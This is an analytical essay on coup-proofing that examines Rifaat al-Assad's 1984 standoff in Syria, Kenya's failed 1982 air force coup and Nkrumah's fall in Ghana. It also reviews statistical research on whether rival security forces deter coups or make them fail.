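The CIA's *Syria* (1983), written that August, described Rifaat's force as the mainstay of Hafez al-Assad's defense against a coup. It said a single brigade from outside Damascus could no longer take power, although this had often happened in the 1950s. It also described the president's inner circle as loyal and identified no obvious contender for his job. Three months later Hafez had a heart attack, and Rifaat began to behave as his successor.

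Rifaat had some reason to expect to succeed his brother Hafez. Abdul Halim Khaddam, the foreign minister, recalled in Al Majalla's *Killings and corruption* that Hafez had twice appeared to want Rifaat as vice president. But when Hafez fell ill, he appointed a committee to run the country and left Rifaat off it. Rifaat then courted army officers. *When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a “legitimate heir”* (Hamidi, 2024) quotes Khaddam as saying that most of them pledged their support. Khaddam was working against Rifaat at the time and may have exaggerated.

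The Defense Companies had about 15,000 men and 280 tanks, according to Time's *His Brother's Keeper*, and they controlled the main roads into Damascus. Rifaat's opponents prepared quietly. Khaddam recalled that Military Intelligence smuggled anti-tank weapons to the Republican Guard, and that the army command moved several divisions to the outskirts of the city, around Rifaat's troops.

Only Haydar's Special Forces could match the Defense Companies in training and arms, according to New Lines' *The Passing of a Syrian General Famed for Brutality*. Rifaat offered Haydar an alliance, but Haydar refused, saying he owed his power and prestige to Hafez.

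On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in Damascus, supported by parts of the 3rd Armored Division. Many of Haydar's men surrounded the television headquarters. The two sides faced each other for over a month without a full battle, although Country Studies' *1982*, on Syrian politics in those years, mentions skirmishes and shots near the presidential palace.

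Hafez was recovering, and in March he began to take away his brother's power. He made Rifaat one of three vice presidents, a post with little authority, and gave command of the Defense Companies to another officer, as Al Majalla's *Rifaat Assad's death in exile is justice denied* recounts. A Soviet envoy, Heydar Aliyev, visited Damascus from 11 to 13 March to help settle the dispute. The religious leaders of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite group, reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's force.

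On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into the capital to seize power. Hafez put on his uniform and drove to his brother's headquarters with his eldest son. The defense minister, Mustafa Tlass, wrote in a memoir that Hafez had left orders to carry out a plan against Rifaat's forces if he was not back within an hour. Rifaat gave way and accepted his brother's authority.

On 28 May Hafez put Rifaat on a plane to Moscow together with Haydar and other commanders who had opposed him. Over the following months he recalled the others to their posts. He cut the Defense Companies down to an ordinary army division on ordinary pay, and some of their men moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard. Quinlivan writes that Rifaat went on to a comfortable exile in Geneva, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian exile is back, but. . . not as before* reported that he returned to Syria later that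 year, with his power base gone.

Quinlivan presents the standoff as proof that parallel forces can block a rapid seizure of power. It is good evidence, because Rifaat had the largest force in Damascus and would have been hard to stop without the other forces. The case also fits De Bruin's view that incentives to resist matter more than coordination obstacles. Rifaat had no trouble reaching Haydar, but Haydar turned him down because he had prospered under the sitting president.

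But the rival guards had help. Regular army divisions surrounded Rifaat's troops, and the Defense Companies' own security chief, Bahjat Suleiman, kept Hafez informed of Rifaat's moves, according to New Lines' *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria*. Hafez also recovered. If he had died in November, Haydar would have owed his loyalty to nobody in particular. Coup-proofing had also created the danger, since Hafez had built the Defense Companies to protect himself.

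### Kinship and shared guilt

Alawites led both sides in Damascus. New Lines cites the historian Nikolaos van Dam's estimate that Alawites made up 90% of the Defense Companies at every rank, and 95% of the officers and 45% of the soldiers in the Special Forces. Many Alawites feared what the Sunni majority would do to them if the regime fell. This fear gave both forces a reason to preserve the regime, and probably to avoid a battle that might destroy it, but no reason to support one brother over the other.

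The CIA (1980) thought it increasingly likely that the Alawite elite would decide that both Hafez and Rifaat had to be removed. It warned that if the Alawites agreed on a change, support for the two men could collapse even in the Defense Companies and the Special Forces. Two guard forces drawn from the same community can check an ambitious commander, but both may desert a ruler if that community turns against him.

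Family ties were no more reliable. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials, who later defected and died violently after returning to Iraq. Haydar, who had saved Hafez a decade earlier, lost his command in 1994 when he reportedly objected to Hafez's sons inheriting power. The CIA's *Syria* (1985) observed that the services watching the army were networks of personal loyalty, already strained by the fight over the succession.

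Quinlivan describes a different bond among Iraq's security men, who had taken part in so much torture and killing that they could not safely change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. During the 1991 uprising, rebels attacked surrendered security men and the families of officials. Quinlivan suggests this may have hardened support for Saddam among people too closely linked to the regime to escape.

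But this kind of complicity protects a regime from its population better than it protects a ruler from his colleagues. Kzar was a notorious torturer. Rifaat had commanded troops at Hama in 1982, where the regime killed about 10,000 people while crushing a revolt. Both men still moved against their superiors. They hoped to take over the regime and keep its protection, so its victims had little chance of punishing them.

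### Three survivors and no comparison group

Quinlivan chose only regimes that had lasted, a weakness De Bruin saw in much of the early research. This excluded rulers like Nkrumah, who had a guard and fell anyway. Quinlivan also did not compare his three countries with similar ones that had no parallel military, so his study cannot show how much more often coups succeed without one.

Quinlivan's best evidence is the change over time within Syria and Iraq, where coups were frequent before these measures and rare afterwards. But he notes that coups were also becoming less common in Egypt and Algeria by 1980, partly because military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems and officers had lost prestige through defeat in war. Those changes might have made coups less likely in Syria and Iraq even without new guards.

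Survival is also a rough measure of success. Kzar's plot and the 1984 standoff both happened in regimes Quinlivan counts as coup-proof, and Time reported that Rifaat's men executed about 100 air force officers for attempting another coup. The regimes evidently defeated several attempts, but it is much harder to tell how many they deterred.

The five elements also appeared together, so the study cannot separate the effect of rival forces from that of money, surveillance or family appointments. They may work only in combination. Ülgül and Demir similarly found in Turkey that a government will struggle to keep ambitious officers out of politics unless it uses several methods at once. The failure of Iraq's party militia at least suggests that a second force needs real weapons, though much else had changed by the time the Republican Guard replaced it.

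*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on coups across the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that the risk to incumbents remained high over their longer spells in office. Longer rule can offset a lower yearly risk. A ruler with a 10% yearly risk who lasts three years and one with a 1% yearly risk who lasts thirty each have roughly a one in four chance of falling to a coup. The Assads stayed in power until rebels drove out Hafez's son Bashar in December 2024. Their guards had been built to stop coups rather than rebellions, and building them had somewhat weakened the army's performance in war.

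## Case studies: who resisted coups, and what happened when new guards were built

Unlike Quinlivan, De Bruin studied rulers who fell as well as those who survived. She examined sixteen coup attempts to see how counterbalancing makes coups fail. She then compared four rulers who built new forces, two of whom lost power to their armies.

### Sixteen coup attempts

Twelve of the sixteen coup attempts failed. Coordination obstacles would appear in these histories as plotters who could not safely approach other commanders, and incentives to resist would appear as forces that understood what was happening and fought anyway. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin found resistance, or the threat of it, to be much more prominent than coordination obstacles.

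A ratio of twelve failed coups to four successful ones does not measure how well counterbalancing works. About half of all coup attempts fail, and a small group of cases can easily contain a higher share of failures, either by chance or because of how the cases were chosen. Failed coups may also be easier to study, because the plotters often testify in court.

De Bruin concluded that counterbalancing affected the outcome of three of the coups she recounts at length, those against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. Accounts of the Kenyan attempt of August 1982 by participants, journalists and a historian show which forces moved and when, and the attempt only partly fits her argument.

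### Kenya's second force

When Kenya became independent in 1963, Kamba and Kalenjin soldiers each made up about a third of its army. The British had kept the Kikuyu out because most support for the Mau Mau rebellion came from them. The first president, Jomo Kenyatta, was a Kikuyu. According to Opalo's *Why are Kenyan politicians politicizing the military?*, Kenyatta secured Kikuyu control of a paramilitary force, the General Service Unit, to balance the army until he could promote more Kikuyu within it.

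The unit was independent of both the army and the police, as Thomas Stubbs explains in *Ethnopolitics and the Military in Kenya*. It could not have beaten the army in a fight, but the government could send it to deal with political trouble without asking the army to take sides. Asking the army to do so might have made officers want to decide political questions themselves. In 1971 the unit arrested the members of a clumsy coup plot. When Kenyatta died in 1978, Moi became president and inherited the unit.

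### The air force plot

In March 1982, airmen at the Nanyuki base, north of Nairobi, began planning to overthrow Moi. Their leader was Hezekiah Ochuka, a senior private who had carved "The Next President of Kenya" on his desk. The Standard's *A not so secret coup and needless deaths* describes how the plotters toured the country looking for money and recruits, and swore each recruit to secrecy. They hoped to win support in every branch of the military, and planned for a tank battalion to take the town of Nakuru.

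Police intelligence had reports of the plot by May. The plotters suspected a captain of informing on them and stopped inviting him to meetings. They struggled to find enough recruits and came to see the barracks as dangerous, so in July Ochuka began taking soldiers to bars and raising the subject after a few rounds.

On 30 July an intelligence officer, Bart Kibati, arrived at the Nanyuki base to arrest the ringleaders. A lieutenant colonel there sent him away, saying the air force would deal with its own men. Ochuka had learned of the planned arrests and moved the coup forward from 3 August to 1 August.

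The plotters faced coordination obstacles. Fear of informers slowed their recruitment, and the threat of arrest rushed them into acting. These obstacles weakened the plot but did not stop it. Many of them arose inside the air force, so they had little to do with the separation between armed forces. That separation even helped the plotters at Nanyuki, where an air force officer protected his men from an outside agency.

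### Who fought back

The rebels moved at about two in the morning. They seized three air bases, the international airport, the post office and the state broadcaster, according to the historian Charles Hornsby. Most of the army was far away on exercises in the north. At about 6:30 the rebels announced on the radio that they had taken power.

The rebels had expected the army and the General Service Unit to join them, but neither did. Hornsby describes a badly organized coup in which many rebels were drunk or looting instead of preparing for a counterattack. They did not seize army headquarters or capture any of the politicians on their list, and they made little effort to reach Moi, who was at his farm with his escort unit.

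The deputy army commander, Mahmoud Mohammed, was still in Nairobi. He asked his superior, John Sawe, to let him command the operation against the rebels, as The Standard's *Major General Mahmoud Mohammed* recounts. His troops recaptured the broadcaster at about 9:30, and a new announcement declared the rebels defeated. Hornsby thinks this broadcast helped end the coup's bandwagon effect, as Singh's theory would predict. The rebels had held the radio for only a few hours, and most Kenyans had spent the morning waiting to see who would win. Army helicopters later fired rockets at the rebels' main base, Eastleigh, and Ochuka fled to Tanzania in a military transport plane.

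The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya* (2024) draws on interviews with four of the army's helicopter pilots, who described how Lieutenant Colonel Chris Kitundu was ordered to take another base, Embakasi, with about 20 soldiers against nearly 200 armed airmen. He told their senior captain that he was prepared to kill, and the airmen surrendered without a shot. Those still at the base had played no part in the coup, and they trusted Kitundu because he had served in the air force until 1979.

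Then men from the General Service Unit attacked the base, presumably thinking that rebels still held it, and the army had to use its helicopters to drive the unit off. A separate chain of command can stop plotters in the military from giving orders to a counterweight, but it can also leave the counterweight unsure which soldiers are loyal. The rebels were confused too. One of their leaders, Pancras Okumu, later testified that when the helicopters appeared over Eastleigh, nobody on the ground knew which side the helicopters were on.

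### Why the coup met resistance

The General Service Unit's contribution is hard to judge. The Star's *Amateurish how 1982's attempted coup flopped* (2020) credits the army and the unit with crushing the revolt. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force*, written that week, reported that rebel planes had bombed the unit's headquarters and killed people there. But Hornsby later wrote that the ground crew sabotaged the bombs and the pilots dropped them over forests, because none of them supported the coup. One of the helicopter pilots also remembered bombs falling in the forest on Mount Kenya, although he named different targets. The early report was probably wrong about the bombing. But Ochuka did ask for an air strike on the headquarters, so by then he evidently regarded the unit as an enemy.

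By De Bruin's theory, the unit had a reason to resist, since new rulers might have disbanded a force built to protect the old ones. But there is little in the available accounts about what its officers were thinking, and they could have had other motives. Ochuka was a senior private, and few officers in any service would have wanted to take orders from him. He had also involved hardly any officers in the plot, which one of the helicopter pilots gave as a reason for its failure.

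The army had a further motive, because soldiers and airmen disliked each other. At Embakasi the two services had stopped sharing an officers' mess, and airmen refused to salute army officers. When airmen suddenly saluted army pilots around midnight, hours before the coup began, the pilots wondered what was going on.

Kenya's 1982 coup attempt is good evidence that a coup fails when other armed men fight it. It is weaker evidence for counterbalancing, because the regular army did most of the fighting. The army and the air force were branches of the same military, so by De Bruin's definition the army was not a counterweight to the air force. If the army had led the coup, the General Service Unit would have faced a much stronger opponent, and we can't tell from what it did in 1982 whether it would have fought.

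The government won. Officials put the number of deaths at 159, while unofficial estimates ranged from 600 to 1,800. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Kenya* records more than 3,000 arrests. Those arrested included the entire air force, even though many airmen had taken no part in the coup.

### Four rulers who built new forces

Kenyatta and Moi had the use of an established force. De Bruin's other comparison concerns the more dangerous period when a ruler is creating one. She set Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana beside three countries in similar political and economic circumstances:

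| Ruler | Period studied | New force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana | 1960–66 | Presidential guard, with a militia planned | Overthrown in February 1966 |
| Modibo Keita, Mali | 1960–68 | Popular militia | Overthrown in November 1968 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | 1968–74 | Paramilitary police | Remained in power |
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | 1959–65 | Paramilitary police | Remained in power |

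*How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) describes how counterbalancing backfired in Ghana. President Nkrumah had been enlarging his presidential guard, the President's Own Guard Regiment. He then asked parliament to approve a popular militia, which he said would support the independence of Rhodesia. The militia would have been separate from the army and was meant to counter it. At the same time, army officers heard rumors that he was about to enlarge the guard again. They already resented losing money and recruits to other forces, and now they feared that Nkrumah meant to abolish the army.

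Army and police officers launched a coup in February 1966, while Nkrumah was on his way to Vietnam and the chief of defense staff was in Addis Ababa. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka, who commanded a brigade in Kumasi, moved his troops south to Accra. They quickly took the presidential palace, the defense ministry, the radio station and the post office.

In a speech explaining the coup, the police commissioner, John Harlley, complained that Nkrumah had spent over half a million pounds a year on a private army and given it modern weapons while neglecting the national army. He also accused Nkrumah of secretly deciding to replace the national army with a militia of fanatics.

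This sequence closely fits the motive to strike early. Nkrumah's plans gave officers less to gain from staying loyal, but the militia he planned did not yet exist to defend him. His existing guard was large enough to anger the army but too weak to hold the palace for long.

The difference between the four countries may lie in how the new force affected the army's standing. A presidential guard with better weapons than the army takes over some of the army's work, and a popular militia can look like a substitute for it. An army can more easily tolerate police, even heavily armed ones, because they usually control crowds and hunt criminals, and no government is likely to send them to fight a foreign war in the army's place. The Strategy Bridge also suggests from these cases that the type of force may affect how aggrieved existing forces become.

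A force that does not threaten the army may still betray the ruler. Ghana's police had their own command and many armed men, and their commissioner helped overthrow Nkrumah. He complained about the presidential guard on the army's behalf. Nkrumah's attempt to protect himself from the army therefore gave the army and police a shared grievance, or at least a shared excuse for the coup.

The two survivors also differed from Nkrumah in other ways. Castro had come to power at the head of a rebel army, which replaced the army he had defeated, so many of his senior officers were old comrades. If Meng and Paine are right about long rebellions, these officers probably trusted him more than Ghana's officers trusted Nkrumah. Cuba also raised a large popular militia in 1959 without provoking a coup, whereas Mali's militia appears to have provoked one. Stevens kept power in Sierra Leone but faced a coup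 attempt in March 1971. His police force may have provoked the army less than a militia would have, but the army was still discontented.

### What a few cases can establish

De Bruin uses process tracing, which means following the sequence of decisions in a case and looking for evidence of what caused each one. This can answer questions that statistics on many countries cannot. A statistical study might find that counterbalancing lowers the average success rate of coups without identifying any coup that a guard defeated. The Kenyan record shows that Ochuka sought the army's support, failed to get it, and lost the radio station to army troops about three hours after his first broadcast. But this one case cannot show how often coups fail for that reason.

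The method also depends on accounts from people who may have reasons to mislead. Harlley was justifying a coup he had just helped carry out, so he had a motive to say that Nkrumah had planned to destroy the army. His speech is better evidence of which complaints he thought would persuade Ghanaians than of why each officer joined. De Bruin describes the plotters as a coalition of Gã and Ewe officers, so ethnic ties may have mattered as well as the army's institutional interests. Okumu gave his evidence at a hearing on whether Tanzania should send him home to face trial. The helicopter pilots were recalling events 42 years later, and they had been on the winning side.

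VanMeter, reviewing for The Strategy Bridge, thought two other influences deserved more attention in De Bruin's cases: personal rapport, with the ruler or between the forces, and poor information about what everyone else intends. Both mattered at Embakasi, where the airmen gave up partly because they trusted Kitundu, and the General Service Unit apparently attacked its own side by mistake. Neither influence fits neatly under coordination obstacles or incentives to resist.

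The sixteen attempts also leave out plots that ended early, such as one in Kenya in 1971 that the government suppressed before it got going. Hornsby calls the 1982 revolt the country's first true coup attempt. Suppose that officers form 100 plots, that informers and failed recruitment end 60 of them, and that armed resistance defeats 20 of the 40 that go ahead. These coordination obstacles would have stopped three times as many plots as resistance did, but a researcher who examined only the 40 attempts would find only the failures that resistance caused. De Bruin's finding is therefore much more certain as an explanation of why coups fail once they have started than as an explanation of everything that keeps rulers safe.

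A simpler weakness of the comparison is that patterns easily arise by chance among only four rulers. The two who built paramilitary police were the two who survived, but this would happen one time in six even if the type of force made no difference. The risk of a false pattern grows if a researcher considers several possible explanations. Suppose five unrelated characteristics each divide the four countries into two pairs. Each has a one in three chance of separating the survivors from the other two, since either having the characteristic or lacking it could match survival. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 87%.

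De Bruin could trace the Ghanaian officers' fear of replacement to particular plans and rumors, which supports her explanation better than the pattern alone would. She also compared types of force using her data on many more countries. The risk of coup attempts was higher after governments created militias or intelligence services, but not significantly higher after they created militarized police or presidential guards. This suggests that in Ghana the planned militia may have alarmed the army more than the presidential guard did.

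## Statistics: coup attempts and coup success across countries

Researchers estimate how often counterweights deter or defeat coups by comparing many countries over many years, usually with one observation per country per year. They use a regression, which separates the influence of several factors, to estimate whether coup attempts are less common where a ruler has divided the armed forces, allowing for the country's income, type of government and history of coups. They then use a second regression, covering only the attempts, to estimate whether coups succeed less often where the forces are divided.

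Most of these studies find that coups fail more often against divided forces, but their results differ on whether dividing the forces reduces the number of attempts. The results differ partly because researchers measure the division in different ways.

### Measuring how divided a country's forces are

Most early measures rely on *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The political scientists Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt used it to calculate an "effective number" of ground forces for 1970 to 1999. They counted armies, marines and paramilitary forces that could fight on land, and left out bodies such as port authorities and maritime police.

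The effective number gives large forces more weight than small ones. To calculate it, divide each force's personnel by the total to get its share, square the shares, add the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

An army of 40,000 and a guard of 10,000 have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The squares of these shares, 0.64 and 0.04, add up to 0.68, so the effective number of forces is 1/0.68, or about 1.47. The guard adds less than one full force because it is much smaller than the army.

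A simpler measure is the paramilitary share, meaning paramilitary personnel as a percentage of all armed personnel. These invented examples show how the two compare:

| Forces | Effective number | Paramilitary share |
|---|---|---|
| Army of 50,000 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Army of 40,000, guard of 10,000 | 1.47 | 20% |
| Army of 20,000, guard of 10,000 | 1.80 | 33% |
| Army of 40,000, two guards of 10,000 each | 2.00 | 33% |
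| Army of 30,000, guard of 30,000 | 2.00 | 50% |

A ruler can raise both figures by halving his army, without recruiting any guards. The last two rows have the same effective number, although plotters in the army would outnumber the guards two to one in the first and face an opponent of equal size in the second. Neither measure accounts for who commands a force or where it is stationed, which are De Bruin's two conditions for a counterweight. Marines under the military's high command increase the effective number, even though plotters who control the high command could give them orders.

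De Bruin (2021), in *Mapping coercive institutions*, describes a dataset she built because researchers lacked reliable figures they could compare across countries and over time. It covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. With it she can count the forces that meet her conditions, but a simple count treats small and large forces alike. For example, Kenya and Togo each had one paramilitary force able to fight on land, according to Powell's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*. Kenya's was a quarter the size of the army, while Togo's, with 750 men, was less than a tenth the size.

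Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, combines several indicators into one coup-proofing score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from the answers to many questions and give more weight to the questions that best separate strong students from weak ones. Jin treats a regime's coup-proofing as the hidden ability, and the number of its security forces, civilian control of cabinet posts, purges and cuts in military spending as the answers. Jin estimates the weights from the data instead of choosing them. The score may describe a whole regime better than any single indicator, but it cannot be used to separate the effect of having several security forces from the effect of purges.

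### Do counterweights reduce the number of attempts?

Powell's work shows that results depend heavily on the measure and the sample. His article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, also from 2012, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that counterbalancing deters coups. According to Jin's summary, paramilitary forces were associated with fewer attempts and fewer successes, while the effective number had no statistically significant relationship with either. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time.

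In the dissertation, Powell extended the data to 2008 and covered 151 countries. He found no significant relationship between coup attempts and the paramilitary share, the effective number, or an older index that combines the number of forces with their size. Spending per soldier did have a significant relationship with attempts. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending lowered the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.3% to 1.9%. The deterrent effect of paramilitary forces is not a secure finding, because it appears in one of Powell's analyses and disappears in a similar one.

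Other researchers who used the effective number also reached different results. *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) lists 42 earlier statistical studies of coups, only four of which included this measure. Bell and Sudduth found fewer attempts where the number was higher, a result significant at the lenient 10% level. Houle's estimate was also negative but not significant, and Powell's estimates had no consistent direction.

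The fourth study may explain the weak results. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argued that the relationship is U-shaped. In their data for 1975 to 1999, the risk of an attempt fell as the forces became more divided, was lowest at about two equally strong organizations, and rose again beyond that. An ordinary regression fits a straight line and can miss such a pattern. If the yearly risk were 5% with one effective force, 3% with two and 5% with three, the best straight line would be flat, and a researcher would conclude that dividing the forces made no difference.

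Böhmelt and Pilster base their argument on research about collective action and polarization. One plausible reading is that two equal forces can each block the other, while in a more fragmented system a plotter needs to defeat or win over only a few small units. But the table shows that an effective number of two need not mean two equal forces. Most of the guards in Quinlivan's and De Bruin's cases were much smaller than the armies they faced. If the U-shape held for rulers like these, enlarging the guard would reduce attempts, but De Bruin did not find this.

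In the broadest test, Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 to examine 66 factors that earlier researchers had proposed as causes of coups. They used extreme bounds analysis, which is meant to expose results that depend on which other factors a researcher includes. Every regression included seven standard variables, covering income, growth, democracy and past coups. The researchers tested each remaining factor alongside every possible combination of up to three others.

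Gassebner and colleagues ran 32,564 regressions that included the effective number, and it was significant in about 1% of them. The estimates were split almost equally between positive and negative, and no other factor had a more even split. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the effective number was significant in about a quarter of the regressions, but the average estimate was still close to zero.

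The test is weaker evidence against counterbalancing than it looks. Given the typical margin of error in these regressions, one additional effective force could raise or lower the monthly risk of a coup attempt by up to about 0.14 percentage points. The average monthly risk is about 0.33%, based on attempts in about 4% of country-years, so the data cannot rule out that another force reduces attempts by two-fifths or increases them by as much. Gassebner and colleagues also did not test for a U-shaped relationship, and they caution that a factor can fail their test and still influence coups. Democracy, income and spending per soldier failed too. Purges passed, but they were associated with more coup attempts, which suggests that a combined score like Jin's may add together measures with opposite effects.

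De Bruin measured counterweights directly and also found that rulers with them did not face fewer coup attempts. Gutmann, reviewing her book, wrote that this matched his research, which had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He wanted the older measures and hers compared on the same data to show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

Averaging across all coup attempts can also hide an effect on some plotters. Albrecht and Eibl argue that the best defense depends on the plotters' rank. If they are right, counterweights may deter one group of officers but not another, and a study that pools all attempts will find a weak effect.

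*The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that rulers in the Middle East and North Africa remained at risk over their longer reigns. It also reports that plotters tended to act soon after a change of ruler or after a very long reign, when the ruler had become a lame duck, and made few attempts in the middle years. A study that happens to observe many rulers in those middle years may conclude that their guards deterred coups, when there would have been few attempts anyway.

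This timing also makes guards look better at deterring coups than they are. A ruler who takes three years to build a guard appears in the data as having one only if he survives those three years. If he falls in his first year, he counts as a ruler without a guard, even if he was about to create one. The most dangerous years therefore count mainly as years without a guard. Controlling for the number of years since the last coup, as Powell does, removes some of this bias.

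### Do counterweights make coups fail?

The evidence on success is more consistent. In Powell's dissertation all three measures of divided forces went with a lower chance of success, and the estimated effects were large:

| Measure | Observations | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Paramilitary share | 231 | 31% lower |
| Index of number and size of forces | 83 | From 69% to 36% |
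| Effective number of ground forces | 141 | From 77% to 22% |

For the first two rows, the change is from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the measure.

These figures are much less precise than they appear. All three results are significant only at the 10% level. For the effective number, the 95% confidence interval runs from a very large reduction in success to no reduction. There are also few coup attempts to analyze, and in a small sample only a large estimate can be significant, so significant estimates are likely to be too large. Böhmelt and Pilster, using a similar measure and an overlapping period, found no support for an effect on outcomes. Powell's article found none for the effective number either.

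De Bruin's finding that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed is more convincing because her measure is closer to the theory. She also considered whether army strength might explain the finding, since a weak army might be both easier to counterbalance and worse at carrying out coups. The Strategy Bridge reports that she found only weak correlations between army strength and either counterbalancing or coup success, so army strength probably explains little of the result.

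Data on 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 suggest that presidential guards make coups fail partly by preventing plotters from capturing the ruler. Plotters who captured the ruler had about an 84% chance of success, while those who failed to capture him had a 25% chance. The estimated chance of capture was 56% without a presidential guard and 28% with one. If guards affected coups only by preventing capture, the success rate would be about 58% without a guard (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) and 42% with one.

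Two cases illustrate the difference. In November 1960, paratroopers and other rebels attacked the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, but his guard held them off until two loyal infantry divisions reached Saigon. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a militia of about 30,000 men, far larger than Diem's guard, but no presidential guard. In August 1975, soldiers surrounded the militia at its stations, away from his house, while others broke into the house and killed him.

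The calculation probably overstates how much presidential guards help. The estimates leave out attempts in which the guard itself took part, which are the attempts in which it protected the ruler least. Capture may also be partly a result of success, since plotters who are already winning will find it easier to reach the ruler. The figures also leave out rulers who were abroad when the coup began, such as Nkrumah, for whom a guard that could prevent capture would have been of little use.

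Once the analysis controls for whether plotters captured the ruler, the total number of counterweights has no significant relationship with coup success. This is compatible with De Bruin's findings. If a guard defeats coups by preventing the ruler's capture, controlling for capture removes that effect. The result suggests that adding more forces may help less than having one that can protect the ruler.

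### The year after a ruler creates a new force

De Bruin's finding that the odds of a coup attempt are higher in the year after a ruler creates a new force is compatible with her finding that counterweights have no effect on the number of attempts, because the first concerns only new forces and the second concerns all of them. Suppose the yearly risk is normally 4%, doubles to 8% in the year after a ruler creates a guard, and returns to 4% for the guard's remaining 24 years. The average risk over the 25 years is 4.16%, which no study of this kind could distinguish from 4%.

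The result for new forces rests on few coup attempts. If rulers had created all 375 forces in De Bruin's dataset during the period it covers, the usual 4% risk would have meant about 15 attempts in total, counting only the year after each force was created. Twice that risk would have meant about 30. The real numbers must be smaller, because some of the forces already existed when the dataset starts in 1960.

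Splitting the data by type of force leaves even fewer events in each group. De Bruin's significant results for new militias and intelligence services therefore do not establish that new presidential guards and militarized police are safer. Suppose a new militia is estimated to multiply the odds of a coup attempt by 2.2 and a new presidential guard by 1.6, with the same margin of error for both. The militia's effect could be statistically significant and the guard's not, even though the data were far too sparse to show a difference between them.

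### Plots that never became attempts

A lower success rate is hard to interpret because a guard can change which officers attempt a coup. Imagine four groups of plotters whose chances of success are 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and who act only if their chance is at least 50%. A new guard takes ten percentage points off every group's chance. It may also anger the officers, so that they accept worse odds:

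| Situation | Lowest chance they accept | Attempts | Average success rate | Expected successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50% | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Guard, no anger | 50% | 2 | 55% | 1.1 |
| Guard, some anger | 40% | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Guard, great anger | 30% | 4 | 45% | 1.8 |

The guard is equally effective in the last three rows, but the success rate falls by 5, 10 or 15 points depending on who decides to act. The third row matches De Bruin's finding of no fewer attempts but a lower success rate. The success rate falls furthest in the fourth row, yet the ruler is as likely to lose power as he was without a guard, so comparing only success rates would make the guard look most useful where it didn't help him.

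Powell tried to correct for this with a selection model, which estimates the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome together. Some causes of an attempt that are missing from the data, such as a plotter's private knowledge that the palace gates will be open, may also affect whether the coup succeeds. The model estimates how closely the unobserved causes of attempts and of success are related, and adjusts its estimates for success accordingly. It works best when the researcher can include a variable that affects whether a coup is attempted but not whether it succeeds. In Powell's analysis of the paramilitary share, almost the same variables appear in both parts of the model, so the correction depends heavily on the mathematical form he assumed.

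Whether Mobutu Sese Seko's rival security forces in Zaire deterred coups or defeated them depends on what counts as an attempt. Mobutu took power in a coup in 1965 and kept it for more than 30 years. Until 1975 his country scored below average on an index of counterbalancing. By 1980, after he had created a series of rival units, it was in the top tenth. According to a 1996 report for the US Army War College, these forces had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell points out that the report's attempts included plots that the conspirators never put into action. Those were not attempts by the usual definition, and Powell concluded that Mobutu's forces had deterred his enemies.

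### Which came first, the danger or the guard?

Rulers do not create guards at random, so comparing rulers who have guards with those who don't can be misleading. Suppose that a guard halves the risk of a coup attempt, and that only rulers in danger build one. Their risk falls from 10% a year to 5%, while secure rulers without guards face a risk of 2%. Rulers with guards would then face attempts two and a half times as often as rulers without them, even though the guards had prevented half the attempts.

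The bias could also run the other way. A ruler who fears a coup may not dare to provoke his army by building a guard, and may wait until he feels safe. Guards would then be associated with fewer coup attempts even if they deterred nobody. Jin notes that some researchers find that rulers do more coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, while others find that they do more as it falls. Without knowing which is more common, nobody can be sure whether the published estimates overstate or understate how well guards work.

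According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin accepts that this problem affects her finding on new forces. She believes that creating a counterweight provokes coup attempts, but concedes that her data cannot rule out that a growing danger led to both the new forces and the attempts.

Recent coup attempts could produce the same pattern. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026; online November 2025) examines how a failed coup affects counterbalancing in autocracies. If rulers often create guards after surviving a coup, many new guards will appear when the risk of another attempt is unusually high. By Powell's estimate, a country that had a coup attempt in the previous year has a 38% chance of another, which falls to 17% after five years without an attempt and 5% after ten. Suppose a fifth of new guards follow an attempt in the previous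 year, and the other rulers who create guards face a 3% risk. The average risk in the year after a ruler creates a guard would then be 10%, even if no officer resented the guard.

Researchers can control for past coups, which appear in the data, but they can't easily control for a warning from an informer or a hostile conversation with a general, either of which might lead a ruler to expand his guard.

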